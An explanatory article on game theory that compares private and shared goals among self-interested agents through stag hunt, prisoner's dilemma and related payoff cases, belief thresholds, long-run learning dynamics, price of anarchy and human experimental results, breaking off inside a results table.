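# Private and shared goals among self-interested agents when nothing rewards alignment

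## What are private and shared goals, and what counts as an incentive to align them?

Members of a group often have goals of their own and also a goal in common. Reaching the common goal may be best for the group, yet nothing rewards an individual member for choosing it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has dealt with this problem since at least 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation that year. These puzzles are usually called social dilemmas. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) describes them as interdependent choices in which individual rationality can lead to poor results for the group. Agents can also neglect a shared goal in situations that are not social dilemmas.

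Suppose there are two agents and three sites. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm, a learning algorithm or a program built on a language model. Each agent has a private site that serves its own goal, and the third site is shared and serves the goal they have in common. The agents choose sites simultaneously, so neither knows the other's choice. Each then receives a payoff, a number it tries to maximize, which is usually called a reward when agents learn by trial and error. A self-interested agent cares only about its own payoff.

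The idea of a private and a shared peak comes from *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021), which simulated two agents with one shared target and one private target each, all equally desirable. The peaks can also differ in height, and how they differ matters a good deal.

### Four payoffs

From one agent's side there are four possible results. Game theorists label them with letters taken over from the prisoner's dilemma.

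| | The other goes shared | The other goes private |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent goes shared** | R | S |
| **The agent goes private** | T | P |

R stands for reward, S for the sucker's payoff, T for temptation and P for punishment. These names suit the prisoner's dilemma but can mislead elsewhere. In one later case, for example, the "punishment" is as much as anyone can earn. Reading the letters as positions in the table is therefore safer. Both agents are in the same situation, so one table is enough.

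"Shared" and "private" can also describe whole policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) fills in the same four cells for video-game-like worlds that run for a thousand steps, by pairing cooperative and aggressive policies and recording what each side earns.

The shared peak is the joint choice in which both agents pursue the common goal, and its height is R for each of them. The private peak is the best an agent can do by pursuing its own goal. Its height is P if the other agent also stays private and T if the other goes to the shared site. A choice is a best reply if it gives the agent its highest payoff against a given choice by the other, and it is dominant if it is the best reply to every choice the other could make. An equilibrium is a joint choice in which no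 agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The collective optimum is the joint choice with the largest total payoff.

Finding an equilibrium requires only each agent's own ranking of the outcomes, but finding the collective optimum means adding payoffs across agents, which makes sense only if a unit of payoff is worth the same to both. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) add payoffs and mention an alternative, John Rawls's principle of judging a group by how its worst-off member fares. In the five cases that follow, the same joint choice is best by both standards. If every agent received the group's payoff, its own goal and the group's would be the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, call such settings pure-motive and contrast them with mixed-motive ones, where individual and collective goals are imperfectly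 aligned.

### Five cases

| Case | R | S | T | P | Total, both shared | Total, both private | T − R | P − S | R − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 12 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 12 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 2 | 12 | −2 |
| E | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In case A, an agent earns 6 at its private site whatever the other does. At the shared site it earns 10 if the other comes too and 0 if it comes alone. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's passage about hunters who need each other to bring down a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Meeting at the shared site is an equilibrium, because an agent that leaves drops from 10 to 6. Both staying private is also an equilibrium, because an agent that goes to the shared site alone drops from 6 to 0. Both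 agents would rather meet, and neither could gain by cheating the other. If they fail to meet, it is because of doubt that the other will come, and the payoffs at the two sites determine how much doubt is enough to keep an agent away.

Case B raises T to 8. An agent that stays private now earns 2 more when the other goes to the shared site, perhaps because the other's work there spills over. An agent whose partner is sure to go to the shared site still does better by going too, since 10 is more than 8, and most definitions still count this as a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lets T equal P or differ from it. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) allows a lone forager to earn either the same as one of two foragers or more. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* has the stricter ordering R > T > P > S, which case B meets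 but case A does not, because its T and P are equal. The difference between the cases matters once the agents can talk. In case B each agent wants its partner to go to the shared site even when it plans to stay private itself, so it has a motive to mislead.

In case C, T is 12, which is above R, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the other agent goes shared, an agent gets 12 by staying private and 10 by going shared. If the other stays private, it gets 6 by staying private and 0 by going shared. Staying private is therefore dominant, and two agents who follow their own payoffs end with 6 each when they could have had 10. Trust does not help them, because an agent that is certain its partner will go shared still does best by staying private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument holds even if each agent knows only its own payoffs. In the stag hunt,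 by contrast, an agent has to form some view of what the other will do.

Two payoff differences distinguish these games. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" for T − R, the gain from choosing the private goal when the partner chooses the shared one, and "fear" for P − S, the loss from choosing the shared goal when the partner chooses the private one. Neither term implies anything about feelings. Leibo and colleagues treat the stag hunt as fear without greed and the prisoner's dilemma as both, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses the same scheme. Greed without fear gives the game of chicken, in which an agent does best to choose the private goal as long as the other chooses the shared one. Fear is 6 in cases A, B and C, while greed is negative in A and B and 2 in C.

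Greed and fear can both be positive even when two agents earn more by staying private, as in case D. Here the private site pays 12 regardless of what the other agent does, and the shared site still pays each agent 10 if both come. Private is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but two agents who stay private earn 24 between them, against 20 at the shared site. The shared peak is therefore not the collective optimum, which is why the two need separate names. Leibo and colleagues rule out such games by also requiring that R exceed P. Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas* describes a similar game called deadlock, with the example of two countries that do not want to disarm and so never reach an arms control agreement.

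The agents in case D lose nothing by ignoring the shared goal, but someone else might. An employer, for example, may want both agents on one project for reasons their payoffs don't reflect. If the project is worth more than 4 to the employer, the total for all three parties is larger at the shared site, but the agents still have no reason of their own to go there.

Case E is flat, meaning that an agent's own choice makes no difference to its own payoff. Each agent earns 10 if the other chooses the shared goal and 6 if it does not. Choosing the shared goal here means helping the other agent, rather than going to a site. *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation* (Bruns and Kimmich, 2021) illustrates this with the pandemic slogan "My mask protects you, your mask protects me." *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*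 (Colman, Pulford and colleagues) studies the structure under an older name, Mutual Fate Control, and gives a domestic example. Alf packs a snack for his son and Beth packs one for her daughter. The children share their food at school, and each is allergic to something the other child's parent might pack. Each parent's choice has no effect on their own child but determines whether the other's child falls ill.

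All four joint choices in case E are weak equilibria, because an agent that changes its own choice neither gains nor loses. We therefore can't predict from self-interest what the agents will do. Small changes in the payoffs can end this indifference. Bruns and Kimmich derive the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt from this one game by breaking its ties. If helping lowers the helper's own payoff by 1, R falls to 9 and S to 5 while T stays at 10 and P at 6, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If helping raises the helper's payoff by 1, R and S become 11 and 7, and helping is dominant.

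Researchers do not agree on which of these situations are social dilemmas. Cases A, B and C all satisfy the inequalities that Leibo and colleagues use. Willis and colleagues also require that an agent's switch to the shared goal raise the group's total whatever the others are doing. In case A, an agent that goes to the shared site alone cuts the total from 12 to 6, and in case B from 12 to 8, so neither qualifies. Case C narrowly fails because the total stays at 12, but raising S from 0 to 1 would be enough for it to qualify. The disagreement is about a label, but it also reflects a practical question about whether a lone attempt at the shared goal helps the group. It may help in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is wasted in these two stag hunts, where a group whose members make such attempts at random could do worse than one whose members never try.

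So observing that agents pursue their private goals doesn't tell us what is wrong, or even whether anything is. Suppose both agents are at their private sites, and an observer convinces each that the other is about to go to the shared one. In cases A and B they would both go, because only distrust held them back. In case C they would both stay, each now expecting 12 at the other's expense. In case D they would also stay, and they would be right to. In case E the news gives a self-interested agent no reason to do anything, because it has no stake in the choice. A remedy that works for one of these problems can be useless or harmful for another. Bruns and Kimmich warn that rules backed by punishment may help with some dilemmas but prove counterproductive when the problem is coordination.

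### Incentives, instructions, dispositions and signals

"Nothing rewards alignment" means that there is no explicit incentive, which is a payment, penalty or reward term that someone adds so that an agent gains by choosing the shared goal. The shared goal can still have a high payoff of its own. In case A its payoff is 10, the most anyone can get. A payment of 1 to every agent that goes to the shared site raises R and S by 1, and a fine of 1 on every agent that stays private lowers T and P by 1. Either way, greed and fear both shrink by 1, and a large enough change turns one game into another. Bruns (2018) shows how a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt and then a game without conflict, switching the rank of one outcome at a time. With the numbers of case C, the game becomes a stag hunt when T falls below 10, and the conflict disappears once S also rises above 6.

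An instruction states the shared goal but does not change any payoff in the table. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built an experiment around the difference between an instruction and an incentive, with payoffs like those of case E. Ten language-model agents hold pieces of information that the others need for their tasks. An agent earns money only from tasks it submits itself. Sending information costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. All ten receive the order to maximise the system's overall revenue. Yadav and colleagues use the term "instruction-utility gap" for the tension between that order and the sender's payoff, which is the same whether or not it sends information. In a separate condition, they add an explicit incentive by paying the sender a small bonus for each truthful answer.

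If an agent follows the order without the bonus, the explanation is its disposition, a tendency it brings to the situation, such as obeying orders, splitting burdens equally or caring about what its partner earns. In case C, for example, an agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own will go to the shared site if its partner is going, because their payoffs then total 20 rather than 12. It does so even though the payoff table is still that of a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) paired language models with scripted partners whose behavior made any contribution to a common target a loss for the model. No model made the best reply, which was to contribute nothing, and two kept contributing when they could no longer change the outcome. Payoffs cannot explain those contributions, and concern for the others hardly can, since they helped nobody, so a fixed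 habit is the likelier cause.

Incentives and dispositions are hard to tell apart in machine learning, because a designer can build concern for the group into the reward that an agent maximises. Willis and colleagues object that the designer often does not explain where the extra reward comes from and relies on an "innate disposition" that independent, self-interested agents would have no reason to adopt. They propose instead that agents hand over part of the payoffs they actually earn. During training, an added reward term is an explicit incentive, because choosing the shared goal increases the learner's reward. If the agent keeps choosing the shared goal after the extra reward has stopped, it is acting on a disposition.

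A signal changes what an agent expects its partner to do, but it doesn't change any payoffs. Suppose the partner says it is going to the shared site, and the agent believes it. In case A, the agent then expects going to yield 10 and staying to yield 6, so it goes. In case C, it expects going to yield 10 and staying to yield 12, so it stays.

Observers can rarely tell from behaviour alone which of these is at work. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose testing this by varying one thing at a time: the payoffs, the information about the partner, or the conditions that make cooperation useful to the cooperator, such as repeated meetings and reputation. They concede that a reputation system creates a kind of payoff, since an agent that helps now may benefit later. They still distinguish it from stated payments because agents can use it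 or ignore it.

An agent's reason for helping affects what it will do next. According to Perrault and Wilder, an agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern for its group should keep helping when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while an agent that helps because copies happen to share its goals should stop. Even a plain sacrifice is ambiguous. A model that gives up credits so that another can earn more may care about the other model or expect the favour back, or the other model may be likely to spend the credits on something the giver also wants.

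## How do the heights of the private and shared peaks decide a self-interested agent's choice?

In case A, going to the shared site is an agent's best choice only if the other agent will be there, and it usually can't be sure of that. The payoffs determine how likely the other agent must be to come for going to be worth the risk.

### How sure must an agent be?

Let p be the probability, in the agent's own estimation, that the other goes shared. Going shared earns the agent R with probability p and S otherwise, an average of pR + (1 − p)S. Staying private earns it an average of pT + (1 − p)P. Comparing the two shows that going shared is at least as good when

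p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the agent gains by going if the other comes, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is what it loses by going if the other doesn't come, weighted in the same way. When R is larger than T, the inequality rearranges into a threshold for p:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The threshold is 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6, in case A and 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75, in case B. The two equilibria have the same payoffs in both cases, 10 and 6. But in case B an agent that stays away while the other goes shared gives up 2 instead of 4, so it needs to be more confident that the other will go shared before it does too.

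Staying private is dominant in cases C and D, so no belief is strong enough to change the agent's choice. The threshold formula gives 1.5 and 1.2 for these cases, but a probability can't exceed 1. In case E, both sides of the inequality are zero for every value of p.

Changing only the height of the private peak in case A moves the threshold a long way. If the private site is worth 2, a 20 per cent chance that the other agent will come is enough to justify choosing the shared site. If it is worth 9, the agent needs to be 90 per cent sure, because it risks 9 to gain 1. Raising the shared peak lowers the threshold. With the private site back at 6, a shared peak of 20 brings it down to 0.3. Whenever S is 0 and T equals P, as here, the threshold is the ratio of the two heights, P/R.

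The payoffs around the peaks also affect the choice. If an agent that comes to the shared site alone gets 3 instead of nothing, the threshold in case A falls from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43, even though neither peak has changed.

Doubling every payoff or adding 100 to each leaves the threshold unchanged. So does any bonus that depends only on what the *other* agent does. Suppose each agent in case A gets an extra 5 whenever its partner stays private, so that S becomes 5 and P becomes 11. An agent's own choice of site doesn't affect whether it gets the 5, so its decision is the same as before and the threshold is still 0.6. But two agents at their private sites now earn 22 between them, against 20 at the shared site, so the shared goal is no longer the collective optimum.

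### Risk dominance and basins of attraction

An agent can use the threshold only if it has a value of p to compare with it, and the payoffs don't determine that value. Each agent's best choice depends on what the other expects, which depends on what the other thinks the first expects. In a stag hunt, either site is consistent with this reasoning. Game theorists call the resulting doubt strategic uncertainty, and it remains even when both agents know every payoff in the table.

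An agent that knows nothing about its partner might treat the partner's two choices as equally likely. In case A, it would then earn 5 on average by going shared and 6 by staying private. The private choice is therefore risk dominant, a term that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, states their criterion as a comparison of losses. An agent loses P − S if it abandons the private equilibrium alone and R − T if it abandons the shared equilibrium alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss. Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, payoff dominance, favours the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

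The two criteria select different equilibria in case A, where the shared equilibrium yields more but an agent loses more by leaving the private one (6 against 4). In a stag hunt where the private site yields only 2, both criteria select the shared equilibrium. The switch comes at a private peak of 5, half the height of the shared one. An agent with no information about its partner therefore has reason to choose the shared peak only if it is more than twice as high as the private peak, at least when a lone visitor to the shared peak gets nothing.

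The range of beliefs for which a choice is the best reply is its basin of attraction. In case A, the private choice's basin runs from 0 to 0.6 and the shared choice's from 0.6 to 1. The name makes more sense for a large population whose members meet in random pairs and adjust to what they see. If 55 per cent of them go shared, staying private is the better reply, so those who reconsider switch to private. This makes going shared even worse, and the process continues until everyone is private. If 65 per cent go shared, the process runs the other way until everyone is at the shared site. At exactly 60 per cent, nobody has a reason to switch, so this is also an equilibrium, but any small disturbance ends it. Agents there earn 6 on average, no more than if they had all chosen private.

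Basins describe what a best-replying agent would do, but people also respond to other things. Silva cites two games in which the private choice has the same basin, about 0.542. In the first round, 64 per cent of people chose the shared option in the first game and 81 per cent did in the second. Silva attributes the difference to the larger gap between the equilibrium payoffs in the second game.

### Which peak does gradual adjustment favour?

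Suppose that the two agents do not reason about each other. They take turns reconsidering, and each moves to whichever site gives it the higher payoff given where the other is now. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed how to study many such processes with a single function, which they called a potential. It assigns a number to every joint choice, and when one agent changes its own choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. A game with such a function is a potential game. Agents who improve their own payoffs one at a time therefore raise the potential with each move, and they stop at one of its local peaks.

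Case A is a potential game. We can set its potential to 0 for the two joint choices in which one agent is at its private site and the other is at the shared site. If the agent at its private site moves to the shared one, its payoff rises from 6 to 10, so the potential when both are at the shared site is 4. If the agent at the shared site moves to its private one instead, its payoff rises from 0 to 6, so the potential when both are at private sites is 6. The potential peaks at both equilibria, but the private peak is higher even though each agent's payoff there is 6 rather than 10.

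In any game of this form, the same steps give a potential of R − T at the shared equilibrium and P − S at the private one. These differences are the losses from deviating alone, which Harsanyi and Selten compare to determine risk dominance, so the potential is higher at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The total payoff, which in case A is 20 at one equilibrium and 12 at the other, does not affect which potential is higher.

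If agents never make mistakes, the height of the potential hardly matters, because they stay at whichever peak they reach first. It matters a great deal if they sometimes choose the worse option. A common model has an agent pick each option with a probability proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that option's payoff, which makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. An agent whose partner is at the shared site loses 4 by straying, and does so 1.8 per cent of the times it reconsiders. If its partner is private, it loses 6 by straying, and does so only 0.25 per cent of the time. The pair therefore leaves the shared equilibrium about seven times as readily as the private one. In the long run, both agents are private about 88 per cent of the time and both are at the shared site about 12 per cent of the time.

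Higher stakes make the pair spend even more of its time at the private equilibrium. If every payoff in case A doubles, the threshold remains 0.6, but each mistake loses an agent twice as much, so agents make fewer mistakes and the private equilibrium's share of the time rises to 98 per cent. Lowering the private peak has the opposite effect. With the original stakes and a payoff of only 2 at the private site, the pair would spend more than 99 per cent of its time at the shared site.

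### What happens in the long run

Two papers from 1993 showed that this tendency holds under more than one rule for making mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which successful choices spread and random changes of choice, called mutations, keep occurring. They proved that in games with two options and two symmetric equilibria, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium as mutations become rare.

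It takes fewer simultaneous errors to move the population from shared to private than from private to shared. Suppose 100 agents have the payoffs of case A, and each plays the best reply to what the population did last time, except that one time in ten it does the opposite. If everyone is private, at least 61 agents must err at once before shared becomes the best reply, whereas if everyone is shared, 41 errors are enough to make private the best reply. Both events are extremely unlikely, but the second is more than 10^19 times as likely as the first, and this ratio grows without limit as the error rate falls towards zero.

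Peyton Young reached a similar result in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) with agents who know even less. In each period, a few players are drawn at random from a large population, and each responds to an incomplete sample of past play. If players make no mistakes, play in a large class of games settles into one equilibrium, which Young interprets as a convention. If they occasionally make mistakes, society sometimes switches conventions, and as mistakes become rarer, only some conventions keep a positive probability. In games with two agents and two options, these are essentially the risk-dominant conventions, but in larger games they may not be.

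The relevance of these theorems to an actual group depends on how long the long run is. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's observation that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population between equilibria. In the example above, 100 agents who start at the shared site should expect to stay there for around 2 × 10^15 rounds. The theorem is true for them but irrelevant, because what matters is where they started. A group of ten switches much sooner, since five simultaneous errors are enough to break up the shared equilibrium and these occur about once in 600 rounds. Returning to it requires seven errors and takes about 110,000 rounds. *Coalitional stochastic stability* also notes that switches come sooner when a population can move through a series of states that lie close to one another.

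The result also depends on how mistakes arise. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that, with suitably chosen error rates, any stable state can be the one that survives. If, among the 100 agents, those at the shared site err one time in 100 while those at their private sites still err one time in ten, then 41 errors at the shared site become rarer than 61 at the private ones, and the population ends up favouring the shared equilibrium. The theorems therefore depend on mistakes being about equally common everywhere, and there is no general reason why they should be. However, the payoff-sensitive rule described earlier shifts error rates in the opposite direction. In case A, it makes agents more careful at the private peak, where a mistake loses them more.

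### Copying others instead of predicting them

An agent can play a best reply, choosing the action with the highest payoff given what everyone is doing, or it can copy those who are doing well. With two options, a population ends up in the same place under either rule, but with more options the outcomes can differ. Golman and Page (2009), in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, compared the two rules in games with one safe private choice and several possible shared goals. They call best replying "belief-based learning" and copying "cultural learning".

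In Golman and Page's simplest example, the private choice always pays 3, and each of two shared goals pays 1 plus 5 times the fraction of the population pursuing it. A shared goal therefore pays more than the private choice once more than 40 per cent of the population pursues it. Suppose 38 per cent pursue one shared goal, 30 per cent pursue the other, and 32 per cent stay private. The payoffs are 2.9, 2.5 and 3. Under belief-based learning, everyone who reconsiders goes private because 3 is the highest payoff, and both shared goals die out. Under cultural learning, every choice that pays more than the average gains followers. The average here is about 2.81, so the larger shared goal and the private choice both grow while the smaller shared goal shrinks. The larger shared goal soon passes 40 per cent, pays more than staying private, and takes over. Golman and Page prove more generally that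 with two or more shared goals, the basin of attraction of each is strictly larger under cultural learning than under belief-based learning.

They then make some of the shared goals naive, meaning that a predator can rob those who pursue them. Their example is a community that shares the work of looking after its animals, but where no one can be trusted to keep watch and thieves can take the herd. The predator gains more when there are more people to rob. As the stakes rise without limit, cultural learning reaches a workable shared goal from almost every starting point, while belief-based learning reaches one from almost none.

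The second half of that result holds only if the gains from predation grow faster than the gains from cooperation. Robbery is then the best reply while anyone is left to rob, so belief-based learners switch to it in large numbers and abandon even the workable shared goals. Once the naive goals have no followers left, robbery yields nothing and the safe private choice is the best one remaining. Under cultural learning, a choice has to beat the population's average payoff to spread, and robbery leaves that average unchanged because robbers gain only what their victims lose. A workable shared goal with a higher payoff than the private choice can therefore keep growing if it is far enough ahead of the other shared goals. Cooperation needs fewer followers to get started when its payoff is larger.

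Golman and Page acknowledge that the contrast is so stark because of how they set up the model. The result still gives reason to doubt that raising the shared peak is enough by itself, since agents who always choose the best immediate reply can move away from it if the payoffs of tempting alternatives nearby rise faster. Having many possible shared goals can also make it harder to reach one. If the private choice has a payoff above 3 in their model, the private equilibrium's basin grows to fill nearly the whole space under both rules as the number of possible shared goals increases.

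### When everyone must join

So far the agent has had to worry about one partner at a time. Many shared goals need a whole group, and some fail if a single member stays away. Suppose n agents each earn 10 if all of them go shared, an agent that goes shared in a failed attempt earns 0, and staying private always pays 6. An agent should go only if the probability that *all* the others will come is at least 0.6. If each of them comes with probability q, independently of the rest, the condition is

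q^(n − 1) ≥ P/R.

With ten agents and the peaks still at 10 and 6, q has to be at least 0.6^(1/9), or about 0.945. A partner who is 90 per cent reliable, which is more than enough in a pair, is therefore not reliable enough in a group of ten.

| Agents who must all join | Required reliability of each other agent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 77.5% |
| 5 | 88.0% |
| 10 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

The requirement is this strict only if a single absence makes the shared goal fail and the agents decide independently. If eight of the ten are enough, an agent needs at least seven of the other nine to come, which has the necessary probability of 0.6 when each is about 75 per cent likely to come. If all ten were still required, with each agent 75 per cent likely to come, the shared peak would have to rise from 10 to about 80. Designing a shared goal that tolerates a few absences may therefore do more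 than raising its payoff. If the agents instead all respond to the same event, so that either everyone comes or no one does, a 60 per cent chance of the event is enough for a group of any size.

A larger group also makes gradual adjustment more likely to lead to the private peak. If everyone starts at the shared site, the first agent to leave loses 4, and each of the others then gains 6 by following. The potential is therefore 50 higher at the private equilibrium for ten agents, compared with 2 higher for two agents. In general, the shared equilibrium has the higher potential only if R is more than n times P, so the shared peak must be more than twice as high as the private one for a pair and more than ten times as high for a group of ten.

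Large groups can also fail when the potential and the total payoff have their highest peak in the same place. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, modelled a population in which some pairs get on and others clash. In one of their examples, each person must choose one of two rooms. Everyone wants to be with friends and away from enemies, and learns from the payoffs of past choices. If the relationships are reciprocal, with both members of a pair liking or disliking each other equally, the game has a potential equal to half the total payoff. Its highest peak is therefore the collective optimum, so the conflict in case A does not arise.

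The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents, and learners usually get stuck at one that is better than random choice but markedly worse than what an all-knowing planner could arrange. Which equilibrium they reach depends on small details of the starting point, so nobody can predict which agents will do well. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that a little randomness in the learning helps a population reach better outcomes. Noise can thus move a group off a poor local peak as well as a good one. When relationships are far from reciprocal, choices may never settle.

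### When agents pull on one shared state

The agents in these examples choose between separate sites. Sometimes there is only one thing to choose, and they disagree about what it should be. Imagine two people in an office with a single thermostat, one of whom wants 18 degrees and the other 22. Measure each person's loss by the square of the distance between the actual temperature and the one they want. At a temperature x the total loss is

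(x − 18)² + (x − 22)² = 2(x − 20)² + 8.

The best compromise is 20 degrees, where the two agents lose 8 between them. This loss comes entirely from the difference between their targets. If they had wanted 19 and 21, it would have been 2. With any number of agents, the smallest possible average loss is the variance of their targets. It would remain even if everyone behaved as well as possible, because the agents have different goals and the world can only be in one state.

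Self-interest adds a further loss. Suppose the thermostat starts at 20 and each person can push it up or down, with effort that adds the square of the push to their own loss. In the only equilibrium, one pushes down by 2 and the other up by 2. The temperature stays at 20, but each now loses 4 from effort as well as 4 from discomfort, so the total loss is 16 instead of 8. Neither gains by stopping alone, since the room would then move 2 degrees further from the temperature they want. An agreement not to push could save the 8 lost to effort, but eliminating the 8 lost to discomfort would require one of them to want a different temperature.

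*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) reports simulations with learning agents that broadly agree with this. When agents competed over one shared state, giving them more closely correlated targets reduced the shortfall in their rewards. When each agent's problem was separate, correlation made no difference to agents that learned independently, as expected if no agent's target affects the others. The simulations also counted against Farzulla's own formula, which combines goal alignment, the size of the stakes and missing information into one "friction" score. A model that treated these effects separately predicted the shortfall better.

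### Measuring the loss

The thermostat's total loss in equilibrium is twice the smallest possible loss. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) uses this ratio, known as the price of anarchy. When agents collect payoffs instead of losses, the ratio is the largest possible total divided by the total at an equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy uses the worst one, and the price of stability uses the best. A value of 1 means that the total at that equilibrium is the best possible.

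In case A the collective optimum is worth 20 and the worst equilibrium is worth 12, so the price of anarchy is 20/12, or 1.67. The best equilibrium is the optimum, so the price of stability is 1. In case C the only equilibrium is worth 12, and both ratios are 1.67.

| Case | Belief needed to go shared | Potential, both shared | Potential, both private | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
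| A | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 1.67 | 1 |
| C | none is enough | −2 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| D | none is enough | −2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| E | indifferent at any belief | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 1 |

The price of stability distinguishes the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma, which the price of anarchy alone can't do. When the price of stability is 1, the best outcome is an equilibrium, so agents who reach it have no reason to leave. When it is above 1, no equilibrium achieves the best outcome, so self-interested agents will not stay there unless someone changes the payoffs. The size of the change needed depends on how far T exceeds R. Case D has a value of 1 in both columns because the agents' private goals are also best for the two of them together.

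Continuous choices can also have the structure of case C. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, each of two agents picks a number between 0 and 1. An agent's loss is the square of its own number plus the square of the distance between the other's number and 1, so each wants its own number low and the other's high. Each agent's best choice is 0 whatever the other does, so both choose 0 and lose 1. If both chose 1/2, each would lose only 1/2. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 2, and there is no other equilibrium that better-informed agents could reach.

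Kwon and colleagues also give a traffic example of Braess's paradox. Four drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by two routes. Each route has one road that always takes 45 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes for every car on it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A new link then lets drivers use both variable roads and skip the fixed ones. A variable road takes at most 40 minutes, with all four cars on it, so every driver prefers it to a 45-minute road. All four take the link, and each trip now lasts 80 minutes. They could get back to 65 minutes if they all ignored the link, but any one of them would then save time by using it. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

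Both ratios depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in case A lowers the price of anarchy from 1.67 to 40/32, or 1.25, but doesn't change the threshold of 0.6 or the agents' chance of ending up at the worse equilibrium.

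## Do people give up a private payoff for a larger shared one?

Most people try for the larger shared payoff at first, but many later give up on it. Silva pooled ten stag hunt experiments with about 2,500 participants, who could not communicate and met different partners from round to round. In nearly all the games, the private choice was risk dominant. In the average session, 61 per cent of participants chose the shared option in the first round and 37 per cent in the last. In 18 per cent of sessions, however, at least 80 per cent of participants still chose the shared option at the end.

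### Raising the private peak

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reanalysed eight earlier experiments with 970 participants in 90 sessions. Many participants played games like case A, where the private option pays the same whatever the partner does. The table rescales those games so that the shared peak is 10 and an agent that chooses the shared option alone gets 0.

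| Private peak | Belief needed to go shared | Chose shared, period 1 | Chose shared, period 8 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.33 | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 69% | 90% | 90 |
| 6.9 | 0.69 | 73% | 53% | 90 |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 60% | 56% | 110 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 41% | 13% | 80 |

People chose the shared site less often when the private peak was higher, and this difference grew with experience. None of these games had case A's private peak of 6, but the results for similar peaks suggest that most people would choose the shared site, at least for the first few rounds. The averages hide large differences between sessions. With a private peak of 7.5, everyone in at least one session chose the shared site in period 8, while no one did in another.

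Russell Cooper and colleagues used a private peak of 8 in 1992, in the first experiment on the stag hunt. According to Silva's figures, the shared choice fell from 57 per cent in their first round to 3 per cent in their last. Results like this gave risk dominance its reputation as the main factor in how people play these games.

### The same peaks with different payoffs around them

In almost three-quarters of the earlier games, an agent had to be between 67 and 80 per cent sure that its partner would choose the shared goal for that goal to be worth choosing. Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment to cover a wider range of thresholds. Seventy students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts at once, on one screen, for 15 periods. They never had the same partner twice.

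In every game both players earned 90 points if they both chose the shared option (R) and 60 if they both chose the private one (P). The relative height of the peaks therefore never changed, and it was close to that in case A. Only T and S varied, which are the payoffs when the two players choose differently. These are the percentages who chose the shared option in period 15:

| | S = 10 | S = 20 | S = 30 | S = 40 |
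|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 25** | 57% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| **T = 45** | 19% | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| **T = 65** | 10% | 20% | 36% | 84% |
| **T = 85** | 9% | 11% | 21% | 50% |

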